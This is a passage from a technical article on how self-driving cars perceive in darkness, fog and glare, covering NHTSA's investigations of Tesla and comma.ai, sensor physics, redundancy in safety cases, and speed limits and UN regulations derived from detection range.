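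One request closely matches the time budget. For each condition that makes FSD hand over control, Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. Tesla must also describe any braking or steering at that point, and list conditions that the system can't recognise at all. The agency counts a crash if FSD was active at any time in the 15 s before it, so the count includes crashes in which the system handed over shortly beforehand. A car at 100 km/h covers 417 m in 15 s.

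In the letter, NHTSA also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The threshold problem described above also arises in this production system, and NHTSA requests information on changes that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any loss of true detections.

The agency also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. The letter doesn't include the document's argument, and the title alone is poor evidence.

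The investigation largely excludes ordinary darkness. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear, and notes that headlamps may clear general darkness, as wipers may clear rain. The investigation therefore focuses on glare, fog and airborne dust, and may provide little evidence about pedestrians in dark clothing beyond the reach of the headlamps.

### What Tesla answers

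Few of Tesla's answers are public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire response. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked for the same protection for information about eight incidents. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests. Tesla didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment in March, according to Transport Topics.

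Tesla has been more confident in public. In an April 2025 earnings call, it said it had developed "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results and for an assessment of whether the technique would have helped in each crash. Even if the claim is right, better handling of glare wouldn't remove fog or dust between the camera and the car ahead.

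NHTSA also questions whether Tesla's publicity encourages drivers to pay less attention. Topka (2025), who directs the defects office, raised this concern in an email, citing a statement about reducing "the need for driver attention". In the July letter, NHTSA lists 15 examples, including Elon Musk's claim in a post that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. This matters for the time budget because a driver who trusts the car in fog will probably take longer to respond.

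Most of Tesla's replies to the letter were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the request about false detections. In mid-October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing. NHTSA had neither determined that FSD has a defect nor sought a recall in this case.

Tesla has continued to change the system. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes from November, in which Tesla claims better speed handling in bad weather and says driver monitoring has become less strict in the faster driving profiles. If drivers look away for longer as a result, they will need earlier warnings.

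### The investigation of comma.ai

A second NHTSA investigation concerns cars running openpilot that crashed into stationary or slow-moving vehicles. Openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software that keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. It runs on a device sold by comma.ai, which owners can add to more than 325 car models.

NHTSA opened its investigation of comma.ai's openpilot on 21 September 2026 after five crashes that killed three people and injured 11, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). The cars failed to detect, or failed to respond to, stopped or slow vehicles in their lane. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes all five as crashes into stopped vehicles.

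In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The emergency lights should have made the police car easy to see, so poor visibility is not an obvious explanation. If the camera image was clear, a monitor that checks only image quality would have found nothing wrong.

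The company had already warned on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect the performance of its cruise control, and that the system has limits in hard braking. This informs drivers in advance, but doesn't alert them when they are approaching a stopped car. The device also has a camera that checks whether the driver is distracted or drowsy. This can shorten the driver's reaction time, but the camera doesn't check whether openpilot has detected the vehicle ahead.

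The cause of the crashes is still unknown. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by a third party, and Infobae reports that other crashes may also have involved modified software. NHTSA has not determined that there is a defect, and it first has to establish which hardware and software each car was using. Neither comma.ai nor its founder, George Hotz, responded to requests for comment.

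## Do radar, lidar and thermal cameras close the gap?

A car whose cameras can't see far enough has to slow down unless another sensor detects what they miss. To pass the test in the worked safety case, that sensor has to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat standing still 110 m away on an unlit road.

### Lidar

Lidar supplies its own light, and darkness even helps slightly, because sunlight adds noise to the detector. If a surface is wider than the laser beam, the light it returns is proportional to

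ρ/*z*²,

where *z* is the distance and ρ is the share of the laser light that the surface reflects. Headlamp light weakens with distance in the same way, but a laser concentrates its energy in a small spot, and the receiver can filter out other wavelengths.

The maximum range therefore grows with the square root of ρ. One of the KITScenes lidars reaches 250 m on a surface that reflects 10% of the light. By this rule, it would reach about 177 m at 5% and 112 m at 2%, which is barely enough for the test. The range depends on how well the coat reflects infrared light, and only some black dyes reflect it well. The long-range lidars that Schwarzkopf and colleagues used operate at 1,550 nm, a wavelength that water absorbs strongly, so a wet coat returns less light than a dry one.

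Sparse measurements are a second limit. With the angular spacing of that KITScenes lidar, each sweep takes about five measurements of a pedestrian at 110 m. These may show that something solid is in the lane, but they're hardly enough to distinguish a person from a post.

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. If visibility is 200 m and fog affects infrared and visible light equally, the range for detecting a surface that reflects 10% of the light falls from 250 m to about 78 m. That is less than the 93 m a car travelling at 80 km/h needs to stop on a wet road. Rain, snow and spray also produce echoes. Waymo (2026) says its sixth-generation lidar copes better with heavy road spray and with distortion near highly reflective signs.

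Published sensor ranges rarely show how far away a car can recognise a pedestrian in dark clothing. Waymo (2024) announced a set of 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars with overlapping views up to 500 m away, day and night, but the 500 m figure describes the sensors' field of view, not the distance at which the car can reliably recognise such a pedestrian.

### Radar

Car radars typically use radio waves about 4 mm long. Darkness and the colour of a pedestrian's coat don't affect them, and fog weakens them very little. The strength of an echo depends on an object's size, shape and material. A car reflects strongly, a person much less, and a wooden crate may return very little.

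For an object narrower than the beam, the signal spreads out on the way there and again on the way back, so the received power falls with the fourth power of distance. Suppose a radar can just detect a car at 300 m, and a pedestrian reflects a twentieth as strongly. The radar can then detect the pedestrian only up to 300/20^(1/4), or about 142 m.

Radar's main advantage is speed measurement. In 20 ms, it can distinguish closing speeds 0.1 m/s apart. The stereo camera in the worked safety case needed two seconds to reach a typical error of 1.1 m/s.

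Radar's angular resolution is poor, because a radar beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. An antenna 10 cm wide produces a beam of about 2.2°, which at 110 m is 4.3 m across, wider than a lane. Separating objects half a metre apart at that distance would take an antenna about 86 cm wide. Imaging radars, such as Waymo's, combine many small antennas to approach the resolution of a larger one.

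This weakness is worse for stationary objects. Radar can pick out a moving pedestrian by speed, but a standing pedestrian has the same speed relative to the car as road signs, guardrails and bridges. Some driver-assistance systems ignore stationary echoes to avoid braking for these. If the pedestrian is standing beside a broken-down vehicle, the vehicle's much stronger echo can hide theirs. With a signal bandwidth of 300 MHz, the radar can separate the two by distance only if one is at least half a metre farther away than the other.

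### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm, so it needs no headlamps. At night, the colour of a pedestrian's coat makes almost no difference. If the coat's surface is 3 °C warmer than the background and the camera's noise is equivalent to 0.05 °C, the temperature difference is 60 times the noise.

Thermal contrast disappears when the background is as warm as the object. After a hot day, asphalt can stay as warm as a person's clothing well into the evening. Lost cargo and a trailer that has stood for hours are close to air temperature, so they may be hard to see in any season.

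Thermal cameras also have fewer pixels than ordinary ones. With an assumed 640 pixels across a 30° view, a pedestrian at 110 m is about 19 pixels tall, compared with 31 in the example camera. A network that needs at least 10 pixels could detect a pedestrian no farther than about 200 m away. A single thermal image doesn't measure distance, so depth estimates have the same scale problem as those from ordinary images. Ordinary glass blocks the infrared that thermal cameras detect, so the camera must be mounted outside the windscreen, where it is exposed to dirt and ice.

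### CRISP, a forecast from cameras and radar

*CRISP* (Song, Liu and Skinner, 2026) tests whether radar improves forecasts of the scene. Its network takes past camera images and radar data from nuScenes and predicts the points that a lidar would measure over the next 3 s. The network uses lidar only in training. The baseline, ViDAR, makes the same kind of forecast from camera images alone.

The table shows Chamfer distance in square metres. This measure compares two sets of points using the squared distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other set, so lower is better. Each model had 3 s of past data.

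| Model | Sensors | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViDAR | cameras | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.38 | 1.73 |
| 4D-Occ | lidar | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.53 | 2.11 |
| LRS4Fusion | cameras and lidar | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| CRISP | cameras and radar | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

CRISP's error is about half ViDAR's throughout, and from 1.5 s onwards it is also lower than that of the model with cameras and lidar. The lidar-only model does no better than ViDAR from 1 s onwards, so network design matters as well as sensor choice.

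A test with smaller models partly separates the effect of adding radar from the effect of changing the network. When Song and colleagues first added radar to ViDAR, the average forecast error at 3 s fell from 2.98 to 2.14 m. Radar measures speed directly, but the error in the speed of detected objects didn't improve (1.19 m/s before, 1.23 m/s after). It fell to 0.49 m/s only when they also changed how the network combined camera and radar data.

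In one low-light scene, ViDAR gradually loses the vehicle ahead, while CRISP keeps predicting its path fairly accurately. Radar is well suited to this scene because vehicles return a strong echo and moving ones stand out by their speed. In another scene, a vehicle is waiting at a red light that is barely visible in the images. CRISP forecasts its position better than ViDAR at first but begins to drift after 2 s. Song and colleagues suggest that the network falls back on how traffic usually moves. Radar can't help there because it can't detect the colour of the light.

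Radar's reported weaknesses also include small and static objects, which are the hardest cases in the pedestrian test. CRISP's grid extends only 51 m from the car, so its results don't cover objects 110 m away.

### The dispute over cameras alone

For nearly two decades, developers agreed that automated cars needed several kinds of sensor to compensate for each other's weaknesses, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Tesla broke with this view in 2016.

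Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, argues in the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that self-driving is "not a sensor problem" but "an AI problem". He says that people drive with their eyes, that cameras already capture enough information, and that developers relied on other sensors because earlier software couldn't extract it. Tesla trains its software on rare events selected from the data its cars collect, which he estimates can amount to 500 years of driving every day.

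The argument holds only if the image contains the information. In the low-beam example, a pixel collected less than one photon from a trouser leg 100 m away, and no amount of training data can recover an outline from that. Better headlamps or more sensitive cameras might make the outline recoverable, so the example supports improving them as much as it supports adding other sensors.

Elon Musk argues instead that extra sensors reduce safety. In a post about "sensor contention", quoted by Electrek (2025), he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He added that this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Three months later, Waymo opened highway rides in three metropolitan areas (AFP, *Waymo Robotaxis to Start Driving on U.S. Highways*, 2025). Musk was wrong about highways, but sensors do disagree, and a car needs a way to respond when they do.

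Probability theory offers an answer to Musk's question. Suppose an obstacle is present in one moment out of 10,000. Radar detects 90% of obstacles and gives a false echo in 0.1% of empty moments, while the camera misses 5% of obstacles by day and 50% at night on an unlit road. When only the radar reports an obstacle, the chance that it's real is about 0.4% by day and 4% at night, so the car might ignore the echo by day but slow down at night. This calculation requires error rates for each condition, and if those rates are wrong, combining the sensors can give worse results than using the camera alone. CRISP's network learns how much weight to give each sensor, but Song and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee reliable behaviour when radar data are missing or contradictory.

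Waymo argues that different sensors fail in different conditions. Its chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that cameras alone are reasonable for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers. But he says in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* that weak sensing makes safety improvements level off too early for systems meant to perform much better than humans. He says using several sensor types also protects against physical problems, such as a leaf covering a camera.

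Waymo's evidence is less conclusive than the company claims. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the data from those miles make it "clear" that cameras aren't enough, but doesn't compare them with data from a camera-only fleet. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that, during training, visibility was far better with all three sensor types than with one or more removed. That comparison is more relevant, but the article gives no figures. It also notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo.

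Crash rates don't settle the dispute either. Electrek (2026) puts the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers, even with safety monitors on board. Tesla's and Waymo's cars differ in software, routes and experience as well as sensors. According to Fortune (2025), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that a lack of comparable safety metrics ruled out a statistical comparison. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla has no matching fleet with radar for comparison.

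A paired test would be much more informative. Engineers could equip one car with every sensor, record approaches to pedestrians on unlit roads, and run a camera-only system and a combined system, trained with equal care, on each recording. If Musk's argument is right, the combined system will sometimes miss pedestrians that the camera-only system finds, or brake unnecessarily more often. If Waymo's is right, the combined system will find pedestrians that the camera-only system misses.

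Cameras alone could be adequate even if the combined system performed clearly better. If the camera-only system completed 6,000 independent encounters without a failure, it would meet the limit of one failure in 2,000 for those conditions, and the extra sensors would improve performance without being necessary.

### What redundancy earns in a safety case

Suppose a car has two perception channels, one using cameras and one using lidar, and brakes if either detects a pedestrian. Each channel fails in 2% of encounters. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in one encounter in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02), which meets the limit of one in 2,000 even though neither channel would meet it alone.

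Now suppose that a share β of each channel's failures has a common cause that disables both. With *p* as the failure rate of each channel, the rate at which both fail is approximately

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

| Common-cause share β | Both channels fail |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 10% | 1 in 430 |
| 50% | 1 in 99 |

The limit allows a common-cause share of only about 0.5%, so even 1% is too high. At 10%, common causes account for 86% of the joint failures, so making the channels more independent would help more than eliminating all their separate failures.

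Shared weather can have this effect even if the channels have no parts in common. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in fog, and each channel fails in 30% of those and about 0.5% of the rest. Each channel's average failure rate is still 2%. Even if the failures are independent within each kind of weather, both channels fail in about one encounter in 220. Engineers can multiply failure rates within a stated condition, but not averages over all conditions. A dark, wet coat could also make camera and lidar fail together, because it reflects little light from the headlamps or the laser.

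Training can also make both channels fail in the same way. If neither channel's training data include people crouching beside a car, both networks may miss them. The camera and radar network in CRISP could also pick up lidar's failures, because it learns from lidar measurements. Where a dark object returned no laser light, the training data contain no points for it, so the network may learn to leave such objects out even if the radar detects them.

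Combining the data in one network gives the sensors another shared weakness. Waymo processes each sensor's data separately before fusing it, according to Carscoops (2026). Fusion may well be more accurate than two separate channels, since weak evidence from several sensors can add up to a detection. But if the fusing network discards a correct radar detection, the car doesn't brake, so a safety case can't simply multiply the sensors' failure rates.

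Waymo also has a separate validation system, which checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. It can reject a path through a pedestrian the car has detected, but it would need its own perception to reject a path through one the car has missed. Waymo's description doesn't mention any such perception.

Fully separate channels can also increase needless braking. If each of two channels brakes needlessly once every 1,000 km, a car that responds to either does so about every 500 km. Requiring both to agree would prevent most of this, but then a miss by either channel would be enough to cause a collision.

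If the channels failed independently, they would need much less testing. To stay within one joint failure in 2,000 encounters, each channel could fail in up to 2.2% of them, and about 135 encounters without a failure would support that claim, compared with 6,000 for the whole system. But the manufacturer also has to show that common failures are rare. In the example with two 2% channels, they may occur in at most about one encounter in 10,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 encounters without a joint failure, more than the 6,000 needed to test the whole system directly. Independence therefore reduces testing only if most of the evidence for it comes from physics and design, such as separate training data and separate braking decisions.

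## Which limits on speed, light and roads follow?

If a car's reliable range is too short even with every available sensor, the manufacturer can restrict how fast, in what light and on which roads the car drives itself. The stopping formula shows how strict those limits must be.

### From range to speed

At the highest safe speed, the car's stopping distance equals its reliable range *R*:

*v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*) = *R*.

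Solving this quadratic equation for *v* gives

*v*_max = *a*(√(τ² + 2*R*/*a*) − τ).

With a range of 60 m, a reaction time of 1 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the square root is 5, so the car can drive at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The table uses the same reaction times and decelerations as the earlier table of stopping distances.

| Reliable range | Car, dry road | Car, wet road | Loaded truck, dry road |
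| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 64 km/h | 56 km/h | 54 km/h |
| 75 m | 82 km/h | 71 km/h | 69 km/h |
| 100 m | 97 km/h | 83 km/h | 82 km/h |
| 150 m | 123 km/h | 105 km/h | 105 km/h |

Doubling the range from 50 to 100 m raises the car's maximum speed on a dry road by only half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Safety margins lower that speed. To include them, engineers subtract the gap they want at standstill from *R* and add to τ the time for which perception may lose the obstacle. With a 110 m range, a 5 m gap and a half-second allowance, the worked safety case then gives 80 km/h on a wet road, as expected.

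Darkness reduces *R*. A car that recognises pedestrians at 120 m by day and 60 m at night can drive at 108 km/h by day but only 72 km/h at night. Rain reduces *a*, which lowers the night limit to 62 km/h. The true limit is probably lower, because a wet road reflects much of the headlamps' light forwards, away from the camera.

An obstacle that approaches at speed *u* uses up part of the range while the car is stopping. The stop lasts τ + *v*/*a*, so the obstacle covers *u*(τ + *v*/*a*) in that time. Adding this to the stopping distance and solving again gives

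*v*_max = *a*(√(τ² + *u*²/*a*² + 2*R*/*a*) − τ) − *u*.

For a cyclist riding towards the car at 5 m/s, the 72 km/h limit falls to 56 km/h. At that speed, the car can stop by the time the cyclist reaches it, and the cyclist should be able to steer around it. Stopping isn't enough against a wrong-way driver at 100 km/h, who can still hit the stationary car at that speed.

Obstacles moving in the same direction as the car are much easier to brake for. With the same 60 m range, a car could approach a lorry travelling at 80 km/h from behind at 152 km/h and still slow down in time. A system can therefore drive for years in moving motorway traffic without trouble at a speed too high to stop for a broken-down lorry, so the speed limit has to be based on stationary obstacles.

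### Which range belongs in the formula?

A speed limit based on the average detection distance would be dangerously high. In the earlier example, the average was 150 m, with a standard deviation of 15 m. That distance allows 123 km/h, but at that speed the car would detect half of all pedestrians too late. Detection distance exceeds 101 m in all but one in 2,000 encounters, and a limit based on that distance would be 98 km/h.

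Real detection distances may have a longer lower tail than the normal distribution in that example. Engineers can avoid assuming a particular distribution by using the shortest distance measured in about 6,000 independent approaches. With 95% confidence, no more than one encounter in 2,000 will have a shorter detection distance.

The tolerable failure rate also depends on how often people stand in the lane. The limit of one in 2,000 was based on one such encounter per 100,000 km. If a fence along the road makes these encounters ten times rarer, perception can fail in one in 200 of them and still meet the same target per kilometre. The relevant distance then rises from 101 to 111 m, which raises the permitted speed only from 98 to 103 km/h. Fences help more by keeping people from entering the lane a short distance ahead of the car. If someone steps out 15 m ahead, the car can stop in time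 only from 30 km/h or less, regardless of its sensors' range.

### Limits on light and weather

Using one pooled range for all conditions makes the speed cap too high on unlit roads and too low in good light. Suppose nine in ten encounters happen in good light, with the distances above, and one in ten happens on unlit roads, where the mean distance is 80 m and the standard deviation is 10 m. Across all encounters, all but one in 2,000 exceed 54 m, which allows 68 km/h. On unlit roads alone, one in 200 falls short of 54 m, ten times the limit of one in 2,000. Separate caps would be 62 km/h on unlit roads and 98 km/h in good light.

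A manufacturer can instead restrict night driving to lit roads. Street lamps light a pedestrian 100 m away about as well as one 20 m away, whereas headlamp light falls steeply with distance. But lamps fail, and the gaps between them can be dark. The ODD should therefore specify a minimum light level on the road surface, not just require lamp posts.

"Daytime only" also needs a definition. The car can calculate the sun's height from the date, time and its position, so a manufacturer could define daytime as ending at sunset. To exclude glare from a low sun as well, the manufacturer could require the sun to be at least 10° above the horizon, but at 50° north, roughly the latitude of Frankfurt, that would leave less than five hours of driving on the shortest day of the year.

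Rules against rain and fog work better as measured limits than as outright bans. If a network needs a fifth of an object's contrast to recognise it, a car that has to see 105 m ahead needs a visibility of about 196 m, according to the fog formula used earlier for image checks. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km, so a ban on all fog is easy to explain but stricter than this car needs. A ban on driving in rain can be too weak, because the road stays wet after the rain stops.

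### A fixed limit or one that adapts?

A single fixed speed limit has to suit the worst conditions the ODD permits, so the car that sees 120 m by day and 60 m at night would be limited to 72 km/h even at noon. The advantage of a fixed limit is that testers know exactly which speed to test, and police and passengers can tell whether the car is keeping to it.

An adaptive limit puts the current detection range into the stopping formula. *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles* (Guo, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, develops this idea in simulation. Guo compares the distance at which a camera network detects objects in rain, fog and darkness with the braking distance on different slopes and surfaces. The car counts as inside its ODD as long as the braking distance is shorter than the detection distance. A second network learns to choose the speed by trial and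 error, with rewards for driving fast when it is safe and penalties for collisions. Unlike the stopping formula, which a reviewer can check by hand, a learned speed controller needs its own safety argument.

Adaptation also makes safety depend on how well the car measures its range. If it measures 100 m when the true range is 75 m, it drives at 97 km/h and can hit a stationary obstacle at about 57 km/h. The range used in the formula should therefore be a cautious estimate of the current range, with the measurement error subtracted.

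The range can also shrink faster than the car can slow down. Slowing from 108 to 72 km/h takes 80 m with firm braking and 155 m with gentle braking, including reaction distance. An adaptive limit works well for dusk, which comes slowly, but less well for a fog bank behind a hill. It is sensible to combine a fixed outer limit that the manufacturer has tested with a lower adaptive limit.

### Separate limits for separate manoeuvres

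Light and weather may not be enough to define a limit, because the same poor image can matter more for one manoeuvre than another. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this in *When and How Severely* with Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and produces a planned path and a short written reason, such as that the car ahead is braking.

The model was tested on 1,996 recorded driving clips, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of degradation: four strengths of random pixel noise, darkening, brightening and two densities of artificial fog. For each type of scene, the noise threshold is the highest strength σ at which the average path error stays within 15% of its value on clean images. Across all scenes, the threshold was 50, about a fifth of the full brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 255 as usual. The strongest noise tested was 70.

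The researchers also looked at how severe the failures were. The path moved little when the degradation left the written reason unchanged, but about five times as far on average when the reason changed. These larger shifts fell into six groups, and they call the top two high-severity. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Scene | Clips | Noise threshold (95% interval) | Runs in which the reason changed | High-severity share of those runs |
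| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 (10–70) | 26% | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 (30–70) | 40% | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 (30–70) | 36% | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 (50–70) | 28% | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 (50–70) | 25% | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 (50–70) | 36% | 8.8% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that an ODD should give two values for each type of scene: how much noise the system tolerates and how severe its failures are. Stop signals show why both are needed. The system tolerates more noise there than in lane keeping, but a changed reason is about four times as likely to produce a high-severity shift, perhaps because the model switches between stopping and driving on.

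The severity result is more convincing than the thresholds. All six thresholds are either 50 or 70, their intervals overlap, and 70 was the strongest noise tested. The 15% allowance also permits larger errors for stop signals (37 cm) than for lane keeping (20 cm), because the model's path is less accurate at stop signals even with clean images. A seventh scene type, edging to the right around an obstacle, had a threshold of only 30, but that figure is based on seven clips.

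The researchers attribute the pattern to failures at intersections and stop signals that are rare but large. For intersections, their counts support "large" but not "rare", since the reason changed more often there than in lane keeping. The test didn't measure collisions, and it used artificial noise, which isn't the same as a dark road. Both researchers work for NVIDIA, which developed the model, and they call for tests of other models. The study gives manufacturers a good reason to test manoeuvres separately, but its σ values are no basis for a speed limit at night.

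### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets range and speed requirements for Level 3 systems on motorways that keep a car in its lane without supervision. The first version allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h, and the Dutch vehicle authority RDW describes such a system in *ALKS* as primarily a traffic-jam assistant. The version in force since January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

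The manufacturer declares a top speed and a forward detection range, and the range must meet a minimum set for that speed. The table compares some of these minimums with the stopping distances calculated earlier for a dry road. The third column shows how much reaction time is left if the car brakes at 5 m/s², the deceleration the regulation assumes.

| Top speed | Minimum detection range | Reaction time left | Stopping distance with 1 s reaction |
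| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 1.1 s | 44 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 0.5 s | 72 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 0.5 s | 105 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 0.5 s | 167 m |

Above 60 km/h, the minimum detection ranges leave only about half a second before the car must brake. A car that needed a full second at 80 km/h would still be travelling at 39 km/h after 60 m. But the regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, so it excludes recognition time, which the full second includes. If recognition takes half a second, the obstacle must become perceivable 11 m farther away at 80 km/h, and the two calculations then nearly agree.

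The definition includes the word "reliably" but gives no failure rate. In track tests, the testing organisation checks that the car detects a road user at the declared distance or farther. A few runs can expose a false declaration, but they can't show whether detection fails in one encounter in 2,000.

The minimums assume good grip and good visibility, but the regulation allows for worse conditions by defining two top speeds. The manufacturer declares one for optimum conditions, and the system selects the other for current conditions, based on its actual detection range and braking ability. Up to this second speed, the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane. When visibility drops, the car may slow down, hand over to the driver or prevent the system from being switched on. This combination of fixed and adaptive limits, described above,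 already applies to cars on the market.

At 60 km/h the automated car must stay at least 1.6 s, or 26.7 m, behind the car ahead, and at higher speeds national traffic rules apply. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated car reacts within a second and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs a gap of 27 m to avoid a collision, so the minimum is about right. The gap may be too short if the car ahead swerves around a stationary obstacle hidden behind it. If that car swerves 10 m before the obstacle, the automated car first sees the obstacle from about 41 m away, 3 m less than it needs to stop, and hits it at roughly 20 km/h unless it brakes harder.

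The requirements for pedestrians are weaker at high speed. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the regulation calls for strategies that reduce the potential for a collision. The group that prepared the 130 km/h limit similarly looked for ways to mitigate collisions with wrong-way drivers rather than rule them out, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), a page on a site that collects regulators' working documents.

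Some of these details may have changed since 2023. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the regulations that the UN forum might amend in June 2026.

### The new UN regulation on automated driving

The regulation the same forum adopted in June 2026 applies beyond motorways and leaves more of the calculation to the manufacturer. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, the manufacturer must describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic. The performance requirements are general, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

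This suits a robotaxi in a city better than a table of motorway ranges would. But two manufacturers could derive different night speeds for the same road, and an approval authority would have to judge whether the range and failure rate behind each speed are sound.

The regulation will be numbered 185 and, under the United Nations notification of July 2026, can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. The parallel version for countries such as the United States and China is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. A country that decides it can't adopt that version into national law must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with comments open until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

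### Darkness tests in the US braking rule

The United States has a binding darkness test, but it applies to automatic emergency braking, not automated driving. NHTSA adopted the rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in 2024 and gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. New cars must avoid hitting a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness, and the night tests use low and high beams separately. The fastest pedestrian tests run at 65 km/h.

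With a one-second reaction time and hard braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 38 m to stop from 65 km/h. Passing the test on low beam therefore suggests that the car recognised that dummy at about 38 m or more. With the same reaction time and hard braking, this result supports a limit of 65 km/h but no higher. It is also weak evidence that the car would recognise a person in a darker coat at that distance.

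### Limits that companies have set

The limits companies have announced follow a similar pattern. In 2024, BMW launched its Level 3 system in Germany for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, which requires a range of 44 m by the stopping formula. BMW advertised the system as usable in the dark. In December 2024, Mercedes obtained German approval to raise its system's limit from 60 to 95 km/h, which increases the required range to 96 m. At the higher speed, the car had to stay in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. Mercedes' 2023 permit in California was narrower, allowing use only in daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), and not in heavy rain or fog.

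Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers day and night, and some have used freeways since late 2025. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a common limit on urban freeways, a car needs 113 m to stop on a dry road. Aurora started driverless truck runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, at first only by day and in good weather, and added night driving a few months later. A loaded truck at 65 mph needs about 149 m to stop. The long-range KITScenes lidar would detect a surface at that distance only if the surface reflected at least 3.6% of the laser light, though Aurora uses its own lidar.

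In these examples, the cars with the shortest required ranges drive in traffic jams, and the vehicles with the longest carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. That fits the physics, but a stated limit only shows what a company or an authority permits, not how often perception fails within that limit.

### Dark places on a sunny day

A daytime ODD still contains tunnels and underpasses. If the road surface in an unlit underpass is a thousand times darker than the sunlit road outside, a camera that collects 20,000 photons per pixel from the sunlit road collects only 20 from the underpass. With a read noise of 5, that signal is only about three times the total noise. At 100 km/h, the car has to recognise a broken-down vehicle in the underpass from 105 m away, while the car itself is still in the sun. Cameras can combine short and long exposures to cover both areas, but the longer exposure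 increases motion blur in the dark part of the image.

If 1% of the encounters of a car limited to daytime driving happen in underpasses or tunnels, and perception fails in a tenth of those, these failures alone amount to 0.1% of all encounters, twice the limit in the worked safety case. The manufacturer can test underpasses as a separate condition, make the car slow down before them, or exclude roads that have them. Maps make this practical because bridges and tunnels have fixed locations.

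### Boundaries the car has to notice

Critics can also object that an ODD protects nobody if the car doesn't detect that it has left it. The objection is weak for boundaries known in advance, such as sunset or the end of a motorway, but strong for those that arise unexpectedly. Regulation 157 classes events known in advance as planned, and it lists bad weather, missing lane markings and cargo falling from a truck as unplanned.

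For unplanned events, the car depends on a runtime monitor and on having enough clear road to respond. A boundary that the monitor can't detect shouldn't be part of the safety argument. A limit such as "no pedestrians in dark clothing" is useless, because the car would need to see the pedestrian to know that the limit had been crossed. The manufacturer has to include these pedestrians in the ODD and choose a speed at which the car can stop for them.

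The rules for leaving an ODD are also unfinished. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper to the UN working group with open questions about when the car should bring itself to a safe state and whether it should then switch off the automated driving feature, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety council proposed that the car should bring itself to a safe state if too little time remains for a handover.

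### Slow cars on fast roads

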